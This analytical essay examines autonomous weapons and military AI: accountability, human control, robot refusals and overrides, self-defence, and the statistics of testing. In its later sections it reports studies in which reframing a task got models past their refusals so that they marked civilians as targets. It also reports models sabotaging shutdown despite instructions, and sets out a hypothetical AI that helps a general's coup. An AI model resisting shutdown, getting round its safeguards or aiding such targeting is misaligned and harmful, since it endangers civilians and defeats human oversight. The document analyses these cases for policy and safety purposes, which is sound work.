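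Criminal guilt is also hard to assign. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that knowing what a weapon can do is not enough for a commander to meet the "should have known" standard in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court. A weapon acting at machine speed may give him no warning before it does harm. The report's description of the robot as a tool makes prosecution harder still, because Article 28 covers crimes committed by a commander's forces, and a tool cannot commit a crime. The prosecutor would then have to show that the commander was guilty in his own right, which is hard if he meant no harm.

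The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof avoids this problem by proposing "war torts", which would make the state responsible instead of an individual. The plumber's family could then claim against the state without proving that anybody had a guilty mind. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* also finds that a delay between authorising the weapon and the attack does not free a state from responsibility, since the body that authorised the weapon is part of the state.

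This seems the best answer to most of Sparrow's worry. The state chose to use robots and gains from them, and it can afford to compensate the families. Courts could still punish an officer who sent a robot into a crowded market, or a company that hid a fault. Where everyone took proper care, nobody would or should go to prison. But money cannot give the relatives the explanation that Sparrow thought they were owed. A state can find out who authorised an attack without telling its own citizens anything, so the family would also need a right to see the robot's records.

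## Robots in the chain of command

An army that wants someone to be accountable for every shot could require a human to approve each one. The "eyes on target" requirement is one such rule, though Lin and colleagues expect armies to drop it eventually. Under it, the Predator of 2008 could not fire until its remote operator had the target firmly in view and no civilians in the sights. Lin and colleagues write that the laws of war and the rules of engagement generally require human eyes on the target, presumably in real time. They also give this as a reason for the general ban on land mines, because nobody can see whom a mine is about to kill.

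This overstates the law. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, but it doesn't require a human to be looking when the weapon fires. Artillery crews often fire at places they can't see, relying on an observer's report or a map reference. Eyes on target makes more sense as one good way to verify a target than as a separate legal duty.

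### The ship's gun that fires by itself

In 2008, the Navy's Phalanx gun already worked without human eyes on the target. *Warfare* sorts weapons by the human's place in the decision "loop". With a human in the loop, the weapon can't fire until a person acts. With a human on the loop, it can do some things alone, but a person can always intervene. With the human out of the loop, the weapon is autonomous. The entry puts the Phalanx in the last group, even though sailors may be able to control it, because they can't follow events and react nearly as fast as the gun.

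One of the two arguments Lin and colleagues suggest for stretching the requirement is that the Phalanx is a last line of defence against an imminent threat, such as a missile arriving at night, so the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. This argument is good but applies to few cases. It depends on the missile carrying nobody and on the risk that sailors will die if the gun does not fire in time, and neither condition holds for a robot searching a house. Even at sea the target may have people in it, as when the crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner they had mistaken for a fighter.

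The other argument is that a robot's target-identification software could stand in for a person's eyes if engineers have tested it well enough, even if it sometimes makes mistakes, as soldiers do. This would let almost any well-tested robot fire on its own. But a human operator can also decide not to shoot someone he has identified correctly, such as a fighter who has put down his rifle to carry a child out of a burning house, and tests of identification don't measure that judgment.

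*The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), an essay on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, rejects the proxy altogether. It treats letting a machine decide to kill a person as crossing a moral line, and warns that talk of "thresholds" and "acceptable risk" can obscure what people are deciding. On this view, even a perfect sensor would not be enough. The objection concerns machines that target people, so it does not apply to the Phalanx when the gun is shooting at missiles.

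### What happened to the human in the loop

Lin and colleagues thought one of the few near-certainties about military robots was that keeping a human in the loop would soon "degrade battle efficiency". So far, armies have mostly kept a human in the loop but given that person less time to decide.

*Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) describes how AI systems found and ranked targets for people to approve in the wars in Gaza and Iran. The United States credited such systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran, where its forces struck more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. In Gaza, some Israeli soldiers reportedly had 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. At that speed, one soldier could finish the list in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

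The prediction was therefore right about the pressure but, at least so far, wrong about its effect. A human who approves a target in 20 seconds hardly slows an attack, but can't check much either. It is less clear whether more civilians died as a result. Shoker and Dorsey cite a count of nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days, but nobody knows how many civilians would have died in the same campaign with slower targeting. They consider the public evidence that AI reduces civilian casualties poor and contested.

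One disputed report describes a battle with no human in the loop. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), a Ukrainian drone manufacturer said that two years earlier ten quadcopters had flown toward the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and had killed two Russian soldiers. If the story is true, the test was a kill box and had all the same problems. A later Small Wars Journal article (2026) contrasts it with current American practice, in which AI may help find and rank targets but a human makes the final decision to attack.

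*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills. Commanders could obtain waivers, and defensive systems that must react faster would be exempt. This exemption follows the 2008 report's first argument for the Phalanx. Five seconds would stop a human from approving targets by reflex. But Shoker and Dorsey already find 20 seconds worrying, so five would be a very weak safeguard when the human has to decide who is inside a house.

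### Meaningful human control

Critics of hurried approvals usually ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 introduced into the debate in 2013. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, still list it among the main ways to address the ethical and legal problems of such weapons. People define it differently, and in 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it.

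Eyes on target asks only whether somebody saw the target. Meaningful control also depends on whether that person knew enough, and had enough time and authority, to decide otherwise. The two standards can come apart in both directions:

| | Somebody sees the target | Nobody sees the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control is plausibly meaningful | A drone operator watches a house for an hour before firing | A captain far out at sea switches on the Phalanx when missiles approach |
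| Control is not meaningful | A soldier approves a target from a list in 20 seconds | A buried mine explodes under whoever steps on it |

The captain of a ship with a Phalanx has control over the gun because he knows what it shoots at, where his ship is and how long the gun will be on. This is a better defence of the Phalanx than the idea of a proxy for human eyes. An officer who sends a robot to patrol a town for a week knows much less about what it will meet, however good its sensors are.

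### A robot that refuses to attack a house

Under the first of those conditions, a robot could refuse an order and still be under human control, because the people who wrote its rules may want it to refuse. Lin and colleagues give the example of a commander who orders a robot to attack a house known to harbour insurgents. The robot's sensors can see through walls and detect many children inside, so it refuses because it has been instructed to minimise civilian casualties. Lin and colleagues ask, but don't answer, whether the army should defer to the robot, which may know more about the situation, or to the commander, whose order is legitimate as far as he knows.

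The choice is partly artificial, because the robot can report what it has detected to the officer. Most officers would then withdraw the order, and the 1977 protocol requires them to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the harm to civilians would be excessive. How much the officer should trust the report depends on what else he knows.

Suppose that three in ten houses in the district have children in them. The sensor reports children in 90% of those houses, and wrongly reports them in 10% of the others. When it reports children, the chance that they are there is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. But if soldiers have watched this house for two days without seeing a child, the officer might put the chance at 5% before the report, and the report would raise it only to about 32%. The robot therefore shouldn't automatically overrule the officer just because it has the better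 sensor. Even so, a 32% chance of killing many children is a very good reason to wait if the insurgents aren't about to leave.

The difficult cases are those in which the officer hears the robot's report and repeats the order, or the robot can't reach him. "Autonomous Military Robotics" contradicts itself on these cases. Section 4.5, on rules of engagement, says that a robot programmed never to violate the laws of war would refuse immoral orders, and calls this a substantial argument for using robots. Section 6.1, which responds to Sparrow, says that a properly programmed robot "literally could not disobey orders intentionally". The two sections also make opposite comparisons with soldiers. Section 4.5 says that soldiers learn to follow all orders without fail, while section 6.1 blames them for obeying criminal orders, because they are able to disobey. Section 6.1 is right about soldiers,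 since they have a legal duty to refuse clearly criminal orders.

Ranking the laws of war above orders removes the contradiction, and Section 6.1 itself makes those laws part of the robot's unchangeable goals. A robot that refuses an order to shoot prisoners is then following the military's higher-priority instruction. It disobeys the military only if it breaks the ranking, which would happen by mistake.

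But the ranking applies only once the robot has concluded that an order is unlawful. Whether it is unlawful to attack the house with both insurgents and children in it depends on how many there are of each and how important the insurgents are. To decide that, the robot would still need the number missing from the chapter on programming.

Section 6.1 also puts the rules of engagement in the part of the program that can't change, which seems to be a mistake because commanders write those rules and change them from mission to mission. The robot in the example refuses because of a rule of engagement, so it might be enforcing a restriction that a senior officer had the authority to lift. An army would need at least three levels of instructions, with the laws of war at the top, then the rules of engagement, then the current order, and a record of who may change each level.

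Lin and colleagues also worry that letting robots refuse orders might widen the circumstances in which soldiers may refuse them, "for better or worse". In this case it would probably be for the better, because a soldier standing next to a robot that has just reported that children are present can't claim later that he didn't know about them.

Refusing outright is often not the best response. *R-HTN* (2026) describes planning software with standing directives that outrank a user's commands. When a command would break a directive, one version of the software looks for another way to reach the user's goal. A robot built like this might surround the house and wait for the children to leave. A sensible soldier would do the same, but the robot could be acting against the wishes of a commander who would rather leave the insurgents alone if he can't attack them. It should therefore propose the new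 plan before carrying it out.

With several robots, the army also has to decide which one prevails when they disagree. Lin and colleagues note that robots working as a team may need their own chain of command, and that added complexity creates more opportunities for error. If six robots approach the house and only the one at the back detects children, a majority vote would wrongly overrule it. A safer rule is for one credible report to stop all six until a human has reviewed it.

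### Do AI models refuse unlawful requests?

In 2008, a robot that refused an order was hypothetical. Researchers can now test whether language models refuse orders. The results are relevant to real wars, since Shoker and Dorsey report that forces used such models to identify and rank targets in Iran.

For *From Rogue to Safe AI* (2025), Mavi, Găitan and Coronado wrote 322 requests that openly broke the customary laws of war, such as asking which tactics would best terrorise a population into submission. They sent each request once to each of eight models, and three other models voted on whether each answer was a refusal. Refusal rates ranged from 88.8% for Mistral Large to 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

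The models were much worse at explaining their refusals. OpenAI's o3-mini refused 99% of the requests but gave a reason for only 8%. A general instruction about humanitarian and human rights law raised this to 32%, and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figure from 25% to 98%. If a robot won't attack the house because there are children inside, a refusal that doesn't say so would be nearly useless to the officer in command.

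These requests were far easier to judge than the order to attack the house, because their wording made it clear that they were illegal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) calls the results encouraging but fragile, with no guarantee that such refusals would last through long exchanges or when a model has more autonomy. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute tested three models in 90 simulated crises, each lasting several turns. All three targeted civilian objects, at rates from 16.7% to 66.7%.

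*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the case of the house. Its 136 scenarios were based on real conflicts since 1945 and included difficulties such as human shields and military targets next to protected buildings. Experts in military law wrote checklists, which three language models used to score the answers of nine models. Claude Opus 4.6 made lawful recommendations 92.0% of the time, and the small model Llama 3.2 3B did so 31.0% of the time. Models that identified the legal problem mostly followed the law, so the usual failure was missing the problem. Small models often authorised strikes on hospitals without mentioning that the law protects hospitals.

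Small models matter here because a robot may have to carry its own computer. When the researchers heavily compressed Llama 3.2 3B to save memory, its share of lawful choices fell to 7.5%. It also took an average of 17 seconds to decide, so a robot relying on it would be only slightly faster than the people who made rushed decisions in Gaza. The guidance software in a missile defence gun is a different kind of program and doesn't have this problem.

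Refusal rates ranged from 0.7% to 18.4% across the nine models and tended to rise with lawful choices, with a correlation of about 0.69. These figures don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that a model's refusals are "completely decoupled" from its respect for the law. The pattern of refusals across scenarios is better evidence. The three commercial models refused the scenarios linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict, but no model refused any set in the former Soviet Union, although these involved similar violence. This looks more like caution about a sensitive topic than legal judgement.

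A robot can also refuse too often. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests models on military doctrine and counts every refusal as a failure. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, refused questions about when forces may fire, apparently because of words such as "engage" and "hostile intent". Mavi and colleagues would score a refusal as a success if the request were unlawful. An army needs to know both how often a robot refuses lawful orders and how often it obeys unlawful ones, because a robot that refused everything would never commit a war crime but would leave the soldiers beside it without cover.

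In the most recent and most worrying test, Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), researchers asked models to mark targets in drone and satellite images. They tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). Terrill's *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (2026) reports that about half identified targets as soon as someone asked. In the drone images, the rate at which models marked at least one target ranged from 6% for GPT-6 Astra to 71% for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, according to Wilkins's *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (2026). Reframing the task overcame most of the refusals.

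Marking an enemy tank is lawful, so the 71% is not a rate of war crimes. But the models often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or too badly hurt to fight. Many also marked a primary school beside a military complex in Minab, Iran, which the United States had bombed that February, killing more than 150 civilians. In another exercise, models reported whether people were visible at a series of locations, and strikes followed when they reported people. Most models continued the task after seeing images of the casualties. Vals AI did not measure accuracy or legal compliance in a working weapon, and most of its drone scenes were artificial.

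Vals AI notes that models typically refuse to decide whether to strike. This protects people much less than it seems to, because an army can divide the work. One model can report that people are in the house, another can mark the house on a map, and a simple program can launch the missile. Asimov's dynamite story has the same loophole, since no single robot in it knew that it was hurting anyone.

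The report's expectation that a well-programmed robot "would refuse" holds for orders that sound criminal, but much less for tasks that look ordinary unless someone notices that children are present. Engineers also cannot assume that a robot will obey. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reviews experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown.

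### Overrides and rogue officers

If a robot can wrongly refuse an order, its officers will want a way to overrule it. The same mechanism would also help an officer who wants to commit a crime. Lin and colleagues include such "unauthorized overrides" among their 24 issues and compare the danger to a rogue officer taking control of nuclear weapons. They recommend ethical officers and both procedural and technical safeguards, and they do not consider the worry unique to robots.

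The new danger with robots is that an officer who wants to massacre a village needs only the override, and doesn't have to persuade soldiers, some of whom might refuse or report him. Davidson (2026), in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, imagines a larger case in which a general commands a corps of autonomous vehicles and drones through a single AI system and orders it to seize the Capitol and the White House. With an army of soldiers, the coup would need thousands of people to cooperate.

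Designing a robot to put the law above orders is a safeguard, but somebody still has to decide what the law is. In a variant of the case, the general produces a genuine memorandum saying that the deployment is lawful, from the Justice Department office whose opinions bind the executive branch. The AI finds the reasoning unsound, and doesn't know that the head of the office is an associate of the general. It may assist a coup if it defers to the memorandum, but refusing would put its own reading of the law above that of a legitimate legal authority. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, raised a milder form of the same problem. According to Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026), defence officials wanted to use AI for "any lawful use" without limits set by a company, which leaves the government to decide what is lawful.

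A robot could be allowed to hold fire based on its own reading of the law, but never to attack on that basis, so a mistaken reading would usually lead to a missed target instead of a death. An officer could overrule a refusal only if a second officer outside his command agreed, just as Arkin's design requires two keys to change the legal rules. This would work for the house, where a delay of ten minutes may be tolerable, but not for the Phalanx, because the ship may be lost if the gun holds fire by mistake. Requiring a second officer would stop the lone officer whom the report had in mind, but not two officers who conspired.

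### Should a robot defend itself?

Arkin thought robots could risk holding their fire because they have no instinct of self-preservation. Lin and colleagues ask how practical that is when a robot costs between $100,000 and several million dollars. They ask whether a robot paid for by taxpayers shouldn't be able to protect itself from a person who threatens to destroy it, even an American civilian.

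A robot surely shouldn't protect itself, at least if that means killing. Suppose an army has many robots worth $200,000 each, and on 100 separate occasions a person walks up to one of them and ignores its warnings. Five of these people mean to wreck the robot, and the rest are deaf, drunk, curious or too young to understand. If the robots shoot all 100, the army kills 95 harmless people to save at most five robots, worth $1 million in total, or about $10,500 for each harmless person killed.

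The risk of capture is a more serious reason to let a robot defend itself. Lin and colleagues point out that an enemy usually has to damage a tank or an aircraft heavily to take it, but might trap a robot intact and then study or reprogram it. Still, the robot could keep itself from falling into enemy hands in working order without shooting. It could drive away, call for help, lock its gun or erase its software. Some of these would destroy the army's investment, but the robot would still hold its fire, and much of the moral case for robots depends on that restraint.

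The report concludes that some compromise between restraint and protection may be needed. A reasonable one would allow a robot to fire in defence of nearby soldiers, under the rules that apply to them, but never to save itself. An attacker who disables the robot first may still leave those soldiers exposed. The rule is easiest to accept for cheap machines, and the question of self-defence hardly arises for small attack drones, which armies don't expect to get back.

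### Serving beside a robot that records

Lin and colleagues welcome robots as observers that might deter atrocities, but they list the effect on squad cohesion as a problem. Soldiers who know that a robot is recording them may trust both the robot and each other less. Lin and colleagues say that soldiers shouldn't cover up each other's crimes, but they worry that in unclear situations, a soldier who doesn't know all the facts might hold back help that a comrade needed and was entitled to.

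In the Army's 2006 survey, fewer than half of the troops said they would report comrades. A robot that sent its video to headquarters would be reporting them, so it might deter crimes, but soldiers might also leave it behind or park it facing a wall.

People who work with military robots can become fond of them. For a doctoral study at the University of Washington in 2013, Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 American bomb-disposal specialists. Some named their robots and felt angry or sad when one was destroyed, though they said these feelings didn't affect how they used the robots. But the soldiers controlled these robots and used them to reduce their own risk. Soldiers may not feel the same affection for a machine that decides for itself what to do and reports what it sees.

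The attitudes to autonomy in Moshkina and Arkin's survey also support this. Averaged over six jobs, 87% of the 127 respondents with military experience accepted a human soldier, 79% a robot under a soldier's control and 55% an autonomous robot. Acceptance of the autonomous robot varied greatly by job, with 85% accepting it for reconnaissance but only 32% for crowd control. This is weak evidence about ordinary troops, because about half of these volunteers had also worked in robotics research, which probably made them friendlier to robots than most soldiers. Respondents also judged which jobs a robot should do, not whether they would want one in their own squad.

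The robot's effect on cohesion would depend largely on who sees the recordings. If officers could browse them for untidy uniforms and rude jokes, soldiers would have good reason to resent the robot. An army could instead seal the recordings and open them only when someone dies or makes a serious complaint. That would give up some deterrence, since crimes that caused no death and led to no serious complaint would go undetected, but soldiers would be much more likely to accept the robot.

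## Acceptable risk and testing before deployment

An armed robot may also mistakenly shoot the soldiers who serve beside it or civilians nearby. In a chapter on when such risks are acceptable, Lin and colleagues conclude that an army may deploy autonomous robots once extensive tests indicate that the robots' mistakes are no worse, on average, than a typical soldier's. These tests would have to measure rare errors in conditions like those of war, and they are much harder to arrange than the chapter suggests.

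### Five factors

Lin and colleagues define risk as the probability of harm, and safety as relative freedom from risk. War is an unusual case because armies try to raise the probability of harm to their enemies, although the law forbids some ways of doing so. The chapter names five factors that help decide whether a risk is acceptable:

- **Consent:** whether people take the risk voluntarily. Second-hand smoke is more objectionable than smoking, even if it does less harm, because the passive smoker never agreed to it.
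- **Informed consent:** whether they know what the risk is.
- **Affected population:** who bears the risk. Civilians do not have to accept the same dangers as soldiers.
- **Seriousness:** how bad the harm would be.
- **Probability:** how likely it is. A large asteroid could wipe out humanity, but one is very unlikely to hit the Earth.

Lin and colleagues borrow the idea of proportionality to judge the seriousness of harm. They accept lethal robots in principle, because soldiers already run the risk of death, but would condemn an automated torture device. They give no figures for probability and no method for combining the factors. They do ask how certain anyone can be in estimating the probability of harm, which is the main difficulty.

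### Do soldiers and civilians have to consent?

In their reply to Sparrow, Lin and colleagues conclude that only the chain of command consents to the risk, but that consent does not help a civilian who has not agreed to it. They then consider whether an army must at least inform the people it puts at risk.

"Autonomous Military Robotics" argues that a military need not tell people about the risks its robots pose to them. Enemy soldiers have no right to know about the weapons they face, because surprise is a legitimate tactic. An army should keep the danger to its own troops low, but soldiers have no general right to safety from their own side's weapons, and they already face risks from thin armour and friendly fire. The laws of war require attackers to limit harm to civilians, but not to tell them how likely it is. The report even suggests that explaining the danger to the enemy's civilians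 could count as terrorism.

Lin and colleagues are right that an army doesn't need civilians' consent, since requiring it would ban nearly every weapon, including artillery. But that doesn't mean an army may keep civilians ignorant of the risk. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. The guarded zones that Lin and colleagues propose also work only if everyone nearby knows that the robot will treat trespassers as enemies. Posting a warning sign is not terrorism, because its purpose is to keep people away.

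Soldiers can use information about risks too, even when they have no right to refuse an order. A gunner who knows that a robot's turret sometimes swings by itself can stand somewhere else. Lin and colleagues ask, in their list of 24 issues, whether an army should tell soldiers about new risks from robots, as it might with explosives or anthrax. They leave the question open, but the army should tell them. The accident that prompts the question involved a fault that had already appeared in another country and that nobody had told the army about.

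### Who decides what is acceptable

Lin and colleagues compare three standards for deciding when a risk is unacceptable. They reject the good-faith subjective standard, under which each individual decides, because civilians do not choose the risk and people differ so much in what they fear.

Under the reasonable-person standard, a risk is unacceptable if a fair and informed member of the relevant community would think so. Lin and colleagues doubt that anyone would trust a robot to make this judgement in the field. If nobody would trust it, the robot needs a human operator. An operator with only a kill switch would act after something had gone wrong.

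The objective standard requires evidence or expert testimony. "Autonomous Military Robotics" adopts it as the only plausible standard for autonomous robots, and notes that it is also the one most often defended in law and practice.

Tests might show that a robot wrongly shoots one in every 10,000 people it meets, but somebody would still have to decide whether that risk is acceptable. Lin and colleagues use the typical soldier as the limit, which is a judgement about what is reasonable. They also call acceptable risk partly "socially constructed" and suggest surveying what Americans have believed about it. But most of the civilians at risk would not be Americans, and their opinion matters more. An army would therefore need the reasonable-person standard to set the limit and the objective standard to check whether a robot meets it.

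### The first-generation problem

The best evidence about a robot's fatal errors comes from the deaths they cause. Lin and colleagues call this the first-generation problem and admit that an army might have to "use the first deaths to determine the level of risk". A software company, by contrast, can usually correct its mistakes in the next version without anyone having died.

Their solution is to test in stages:

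1. Engineers test the robot in artificial surroundings with no people present.
2. The tests become more realistic, varied and difficult, and the robot must pass each one before it moves on.
3. The robot meets civilians only at the end, after a safety inspection.
4. The army deploys it fully if its mistakes are, on average, no worse than a typical soldier's.

This is sensible, but it omits a stage in which the robot first patrols among people with an empty gun and the army records every time it would have fired. Like kill boxes, test sites without people reveal little about whether a robot can tell combatants from civilians, and dummies don't run, argue or surrender. Patrols with an empty gun would reveal many mistakes without hurting anyone, although people who know that the gun is empty may behave differently.

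Lin and colleagues also seem inconsistent about how much testing can achieve. In section 6.5 they say that testing should resolve the worries about safety and dependability. In section 7.3 they call it "difficult if not impossible" to certify a robot as error-free, because its program may have millions of lines and test conditions may differ greatly from a battlefield.

The length of the program is not a serious problem for the report's solution, since section 6.5 requires only an error rate as low as a soldier's. A program can contain many undiscovered faults and still meet that standard if they rarely cause errors. The difference between tests and battlefields is a much more serious problem, because if the robot meets different conditions in war, its error rate may be very different from the one the engineers measured.

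### How many tests are enough?

An army would need a great many tests, even if they were perfectly realistic. If a robot wrongly shoots a proportion *p* of the people it meets, and the meetings are independent, its chance of getting through *n* meetings without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, testers need a perfect record over enough meetings that a robot with rate *p* would have only a 5% chance of achieving it. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is about 3/*p* when *p* is small.

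| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed if one error occurs | Time for one robot with no errors, at six trials an hour day and night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 7 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | nearly 6 years |

Nobody knows which row applies, because nobody has measured how often soldiers shoot the wrong person. If soldiers wrongly shoot one in 10,000 people they meet, a robot needs about 30,000 error-free trials to show that it does better.

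An army can shorten the test by using many robots with the same software and adding their trials together. Shared software helps here because any fault testers find in one copy is in all the others too.

Requiring a perfect record would also exclude many good robots. A robot that makes half as many mistakes as soldiers has only about a 22% chance of completing those 30,000 trials without an error. The army would do better to run a longer test and allow a few errors. It should not repeat the test until the robot passes. A robot with exactly the error rate the test is meant to rule out has a 5% chance of passing each time, so it has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

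In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock made the same kind of calculation for driverless cars and concluded that test-driving alone could not show the cars were safe. Carmakers at least know the human rate they have to beat, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it matched that rate.

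In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an online discussion among safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complained that the paper ignored similar work in aerospace from almost 25 years earlier. That work was therefore available in 2008, but Lin and colleagues recommend "extensive" testing without estimating how much that would be.

Another engineer in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* pointed out that this arithmetic leaves out everything the designers knew before the test. If a steel stop prevents a gun from turning towards its own side, the designers can be confident that it won't without running 300,000 trials. The engineer still thought the calculation was useful because it exposes claims that would be too optimistic even if nothing ever changed.

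### When the war differs from the test

A robot's error rate in testing may not hold in war, where conditions change a great deal. Suppose a robot's only fault is mistaking a folded umbrella for a rifle half the time. Engineers test it in a dry region where one person in 5,000 carries an umbrella, so it wrongly shoots one person in 10,000. It has about a 74% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. If it does, the engineers would report with 95% confidence that its error rate is below one in 1,000. The army then sends it to a town in the rainy season, where one person in 20 carries an umbrella, and it wrongly shoots one person in 40.

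More trials of the same kind would not help much, because the engineers need to test in the rain. Running 30 scenarios 100 times each would not give them 3,000 independent trials either. Software that handles a scenario correctly once will probably do so again, so the repeats add little information.

An enemy makes this worse by looking for cases the engineers missed. Suppose the robot never fires at anyone with a white flag, and enemy fighters discover this and carry flags to get close to it. If the army changes the robot so that a flag no longer always stops it from firing, the robot will start to shoot people who really want to surrender. Soldiers face the same trick and also become suspicious. But the robot's advantage over them was supposed to rest on measured error rates, and those measurements no longer apply after the change.

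### The South African gun

Lin and colleagues rely on two accidents to show that military robots had already failed. As far as the public evidence shows, neither involved a machine that made a decision. One accident killed nine South African soldiers and wounded 14 in October 2007, and they describe it as the malfunction of a "semi-autonomous robotic cannon".

Eight anti-aircraft guns in a row, 20 metres apart, were firing at ground targets at the army's training centre at Lohatla. The defence minister, Lekota (2007), told parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* that the guns had an electric mode, in which a computer set the boundaries within which the barrels moved. That day the crews were using the manual mode, in which they aimed a gun and then clamped its barrels in place. The gun at the right-hand end stopped working, and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed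 firing, the gun swung left and fired 15 to 20 shots along the row in under a second. Lekota said 15 people were injured.

Soon afterwards, ITWeb reported that the defence force was investigating a possible software fault. But in January 2008 a military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, according to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*. A part had broken at the joint between the lever that selected hand or motor drive and the gearbox that turned the gun. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

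*Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reported that the board and the police had both ruled out software and human negligence. Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, was sure there had been negligence. He believed nobody had fitted the end-stops, which keep a gun from turning outside a set arc. The public had only the minister's summary of the board's report, and an opposition party later demanded that the government publish the full version, according to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*.

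The gun had automatic functions, but its crew was not using them when it failed. Lin and colleagues could have known this, because the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) described the manual setting four days after the accident, and the board announced its finding eleven months before they finished their report. They still present the case as a failure of military robotics, and they repeat the description unchanged in their 2009 paper.

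The accident is better evidence about the limits of testing. According to Lekota, each of the eight guns had successfully fired between 500 and 800 rounds two days earlier, at least 4,000 in total. If these had been independent trials, the army could have been 95% confident that fewer than about one round in 1,300 would go wrong. But a metal pin can hold for thousands of rounds and then break, so the earlier success was poor evidence about the next exercise. The army had used these guns since 1991, so this was hardly a first-generation problem. A warning from the manufacturer about the failure abroad might have helped more than firing another thousand rounds.

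### The armed robots in Iraq

The other accident involved SWORDS, the tracked robot whose gun a soldier fired by remote control. In April 2008, The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* described robots that had apparently tried to aim at American soldiers. The story was based on remarks by Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat systems, who said "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move". Lin and colleagues cite this story more carefully than they do the one about the South African gun. They mention the later denials and say that the full facts had not yet emerged.

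Later reports made the danger sound much smaller. According to Magnuson's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, Fahey said the turret had moved without a command but the gun had never fired by itself. Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe* lists three uncommanded movements that the manufacturer, Foster-Miller, described to reporters. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint caused another. In the third, a motor burnt out and the robot slid backwards down a hill. All three happened before the robot received its safety certificate.

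The testing had therefore worked, at least by the manufacturer's account, because it exposed the faults before anyone was hurt. But it did not persuade the officers who had to use the robots. Magnuson's *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* describes a demonstration shortly before deployment at which a robot moved by itself in front of Army leaders. Three robots still went to Iraq, where the commander kept them in fixed positions, weighed down with sandbags. The Army's project office said they had not used their guns in combat, and the Army never publicly explained what had happened, according to Shay's *Pandora's Box* (2010).

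The case partly supports the fear of a rush to market. Fahey said that the Army had sped up development to meet an urgent request, without thorough engineering. But the urgency came from the war, not from the congressional deadlines that Lin and colleagues blame.

SWORDS also shows how the first-generation problem can stop a weapon even when nobody has been killed. A Foster-Miller executive complained to Magnuson that the Army could not work out how to use armed robots until it had enough of them to train with. The 80 more that were planned were never built, and three robots behind sandbags could provide no evidence about how they would behave on patrol. Fahey had warned that one bad accident might keep armed robots out of service for 10 to 20 years. No such accident happened, but almost a decade later the American forces still had no armed ground robots in their inventory.

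### Testing military AI in 2026

Both of these machines would have been easier to test than newer AI. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices to assess whether they suit AI agents that help commanders plan and direct operations. These agents pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own tools and sources of information. The United States launched such a system, Agent Network, in June 2026 and promised "rigorous testing".

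They found that the established methods make eight assumptions, all of which hold less well for agents. One is that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process. But each step an agent takes affects the next, so a small early difference can change the whole result. Testers who treat related errors as independent will be too confident in their estimate of the error rate.

Another assumption is that test results stay valid until somebody changes the system. But an agent with a memory changes as it works, so even if the army freezes the underlying model, the agent it uses next month will differ slightly from the one it tested.

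Sampling is also harder. Testers usually group similar cases and try one from each group. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes moving two military units. Moving the first, a maintenance unit, does little harm. The second protects the main attacking force, and moving it would leave that force exposed an hour before its attack. A tester who groups both as "moving a unit" might try only the maintenance unit. Vals AI's finding that rewording a task overcame most refusals is a real example of a small change to a test greatly changing the result.

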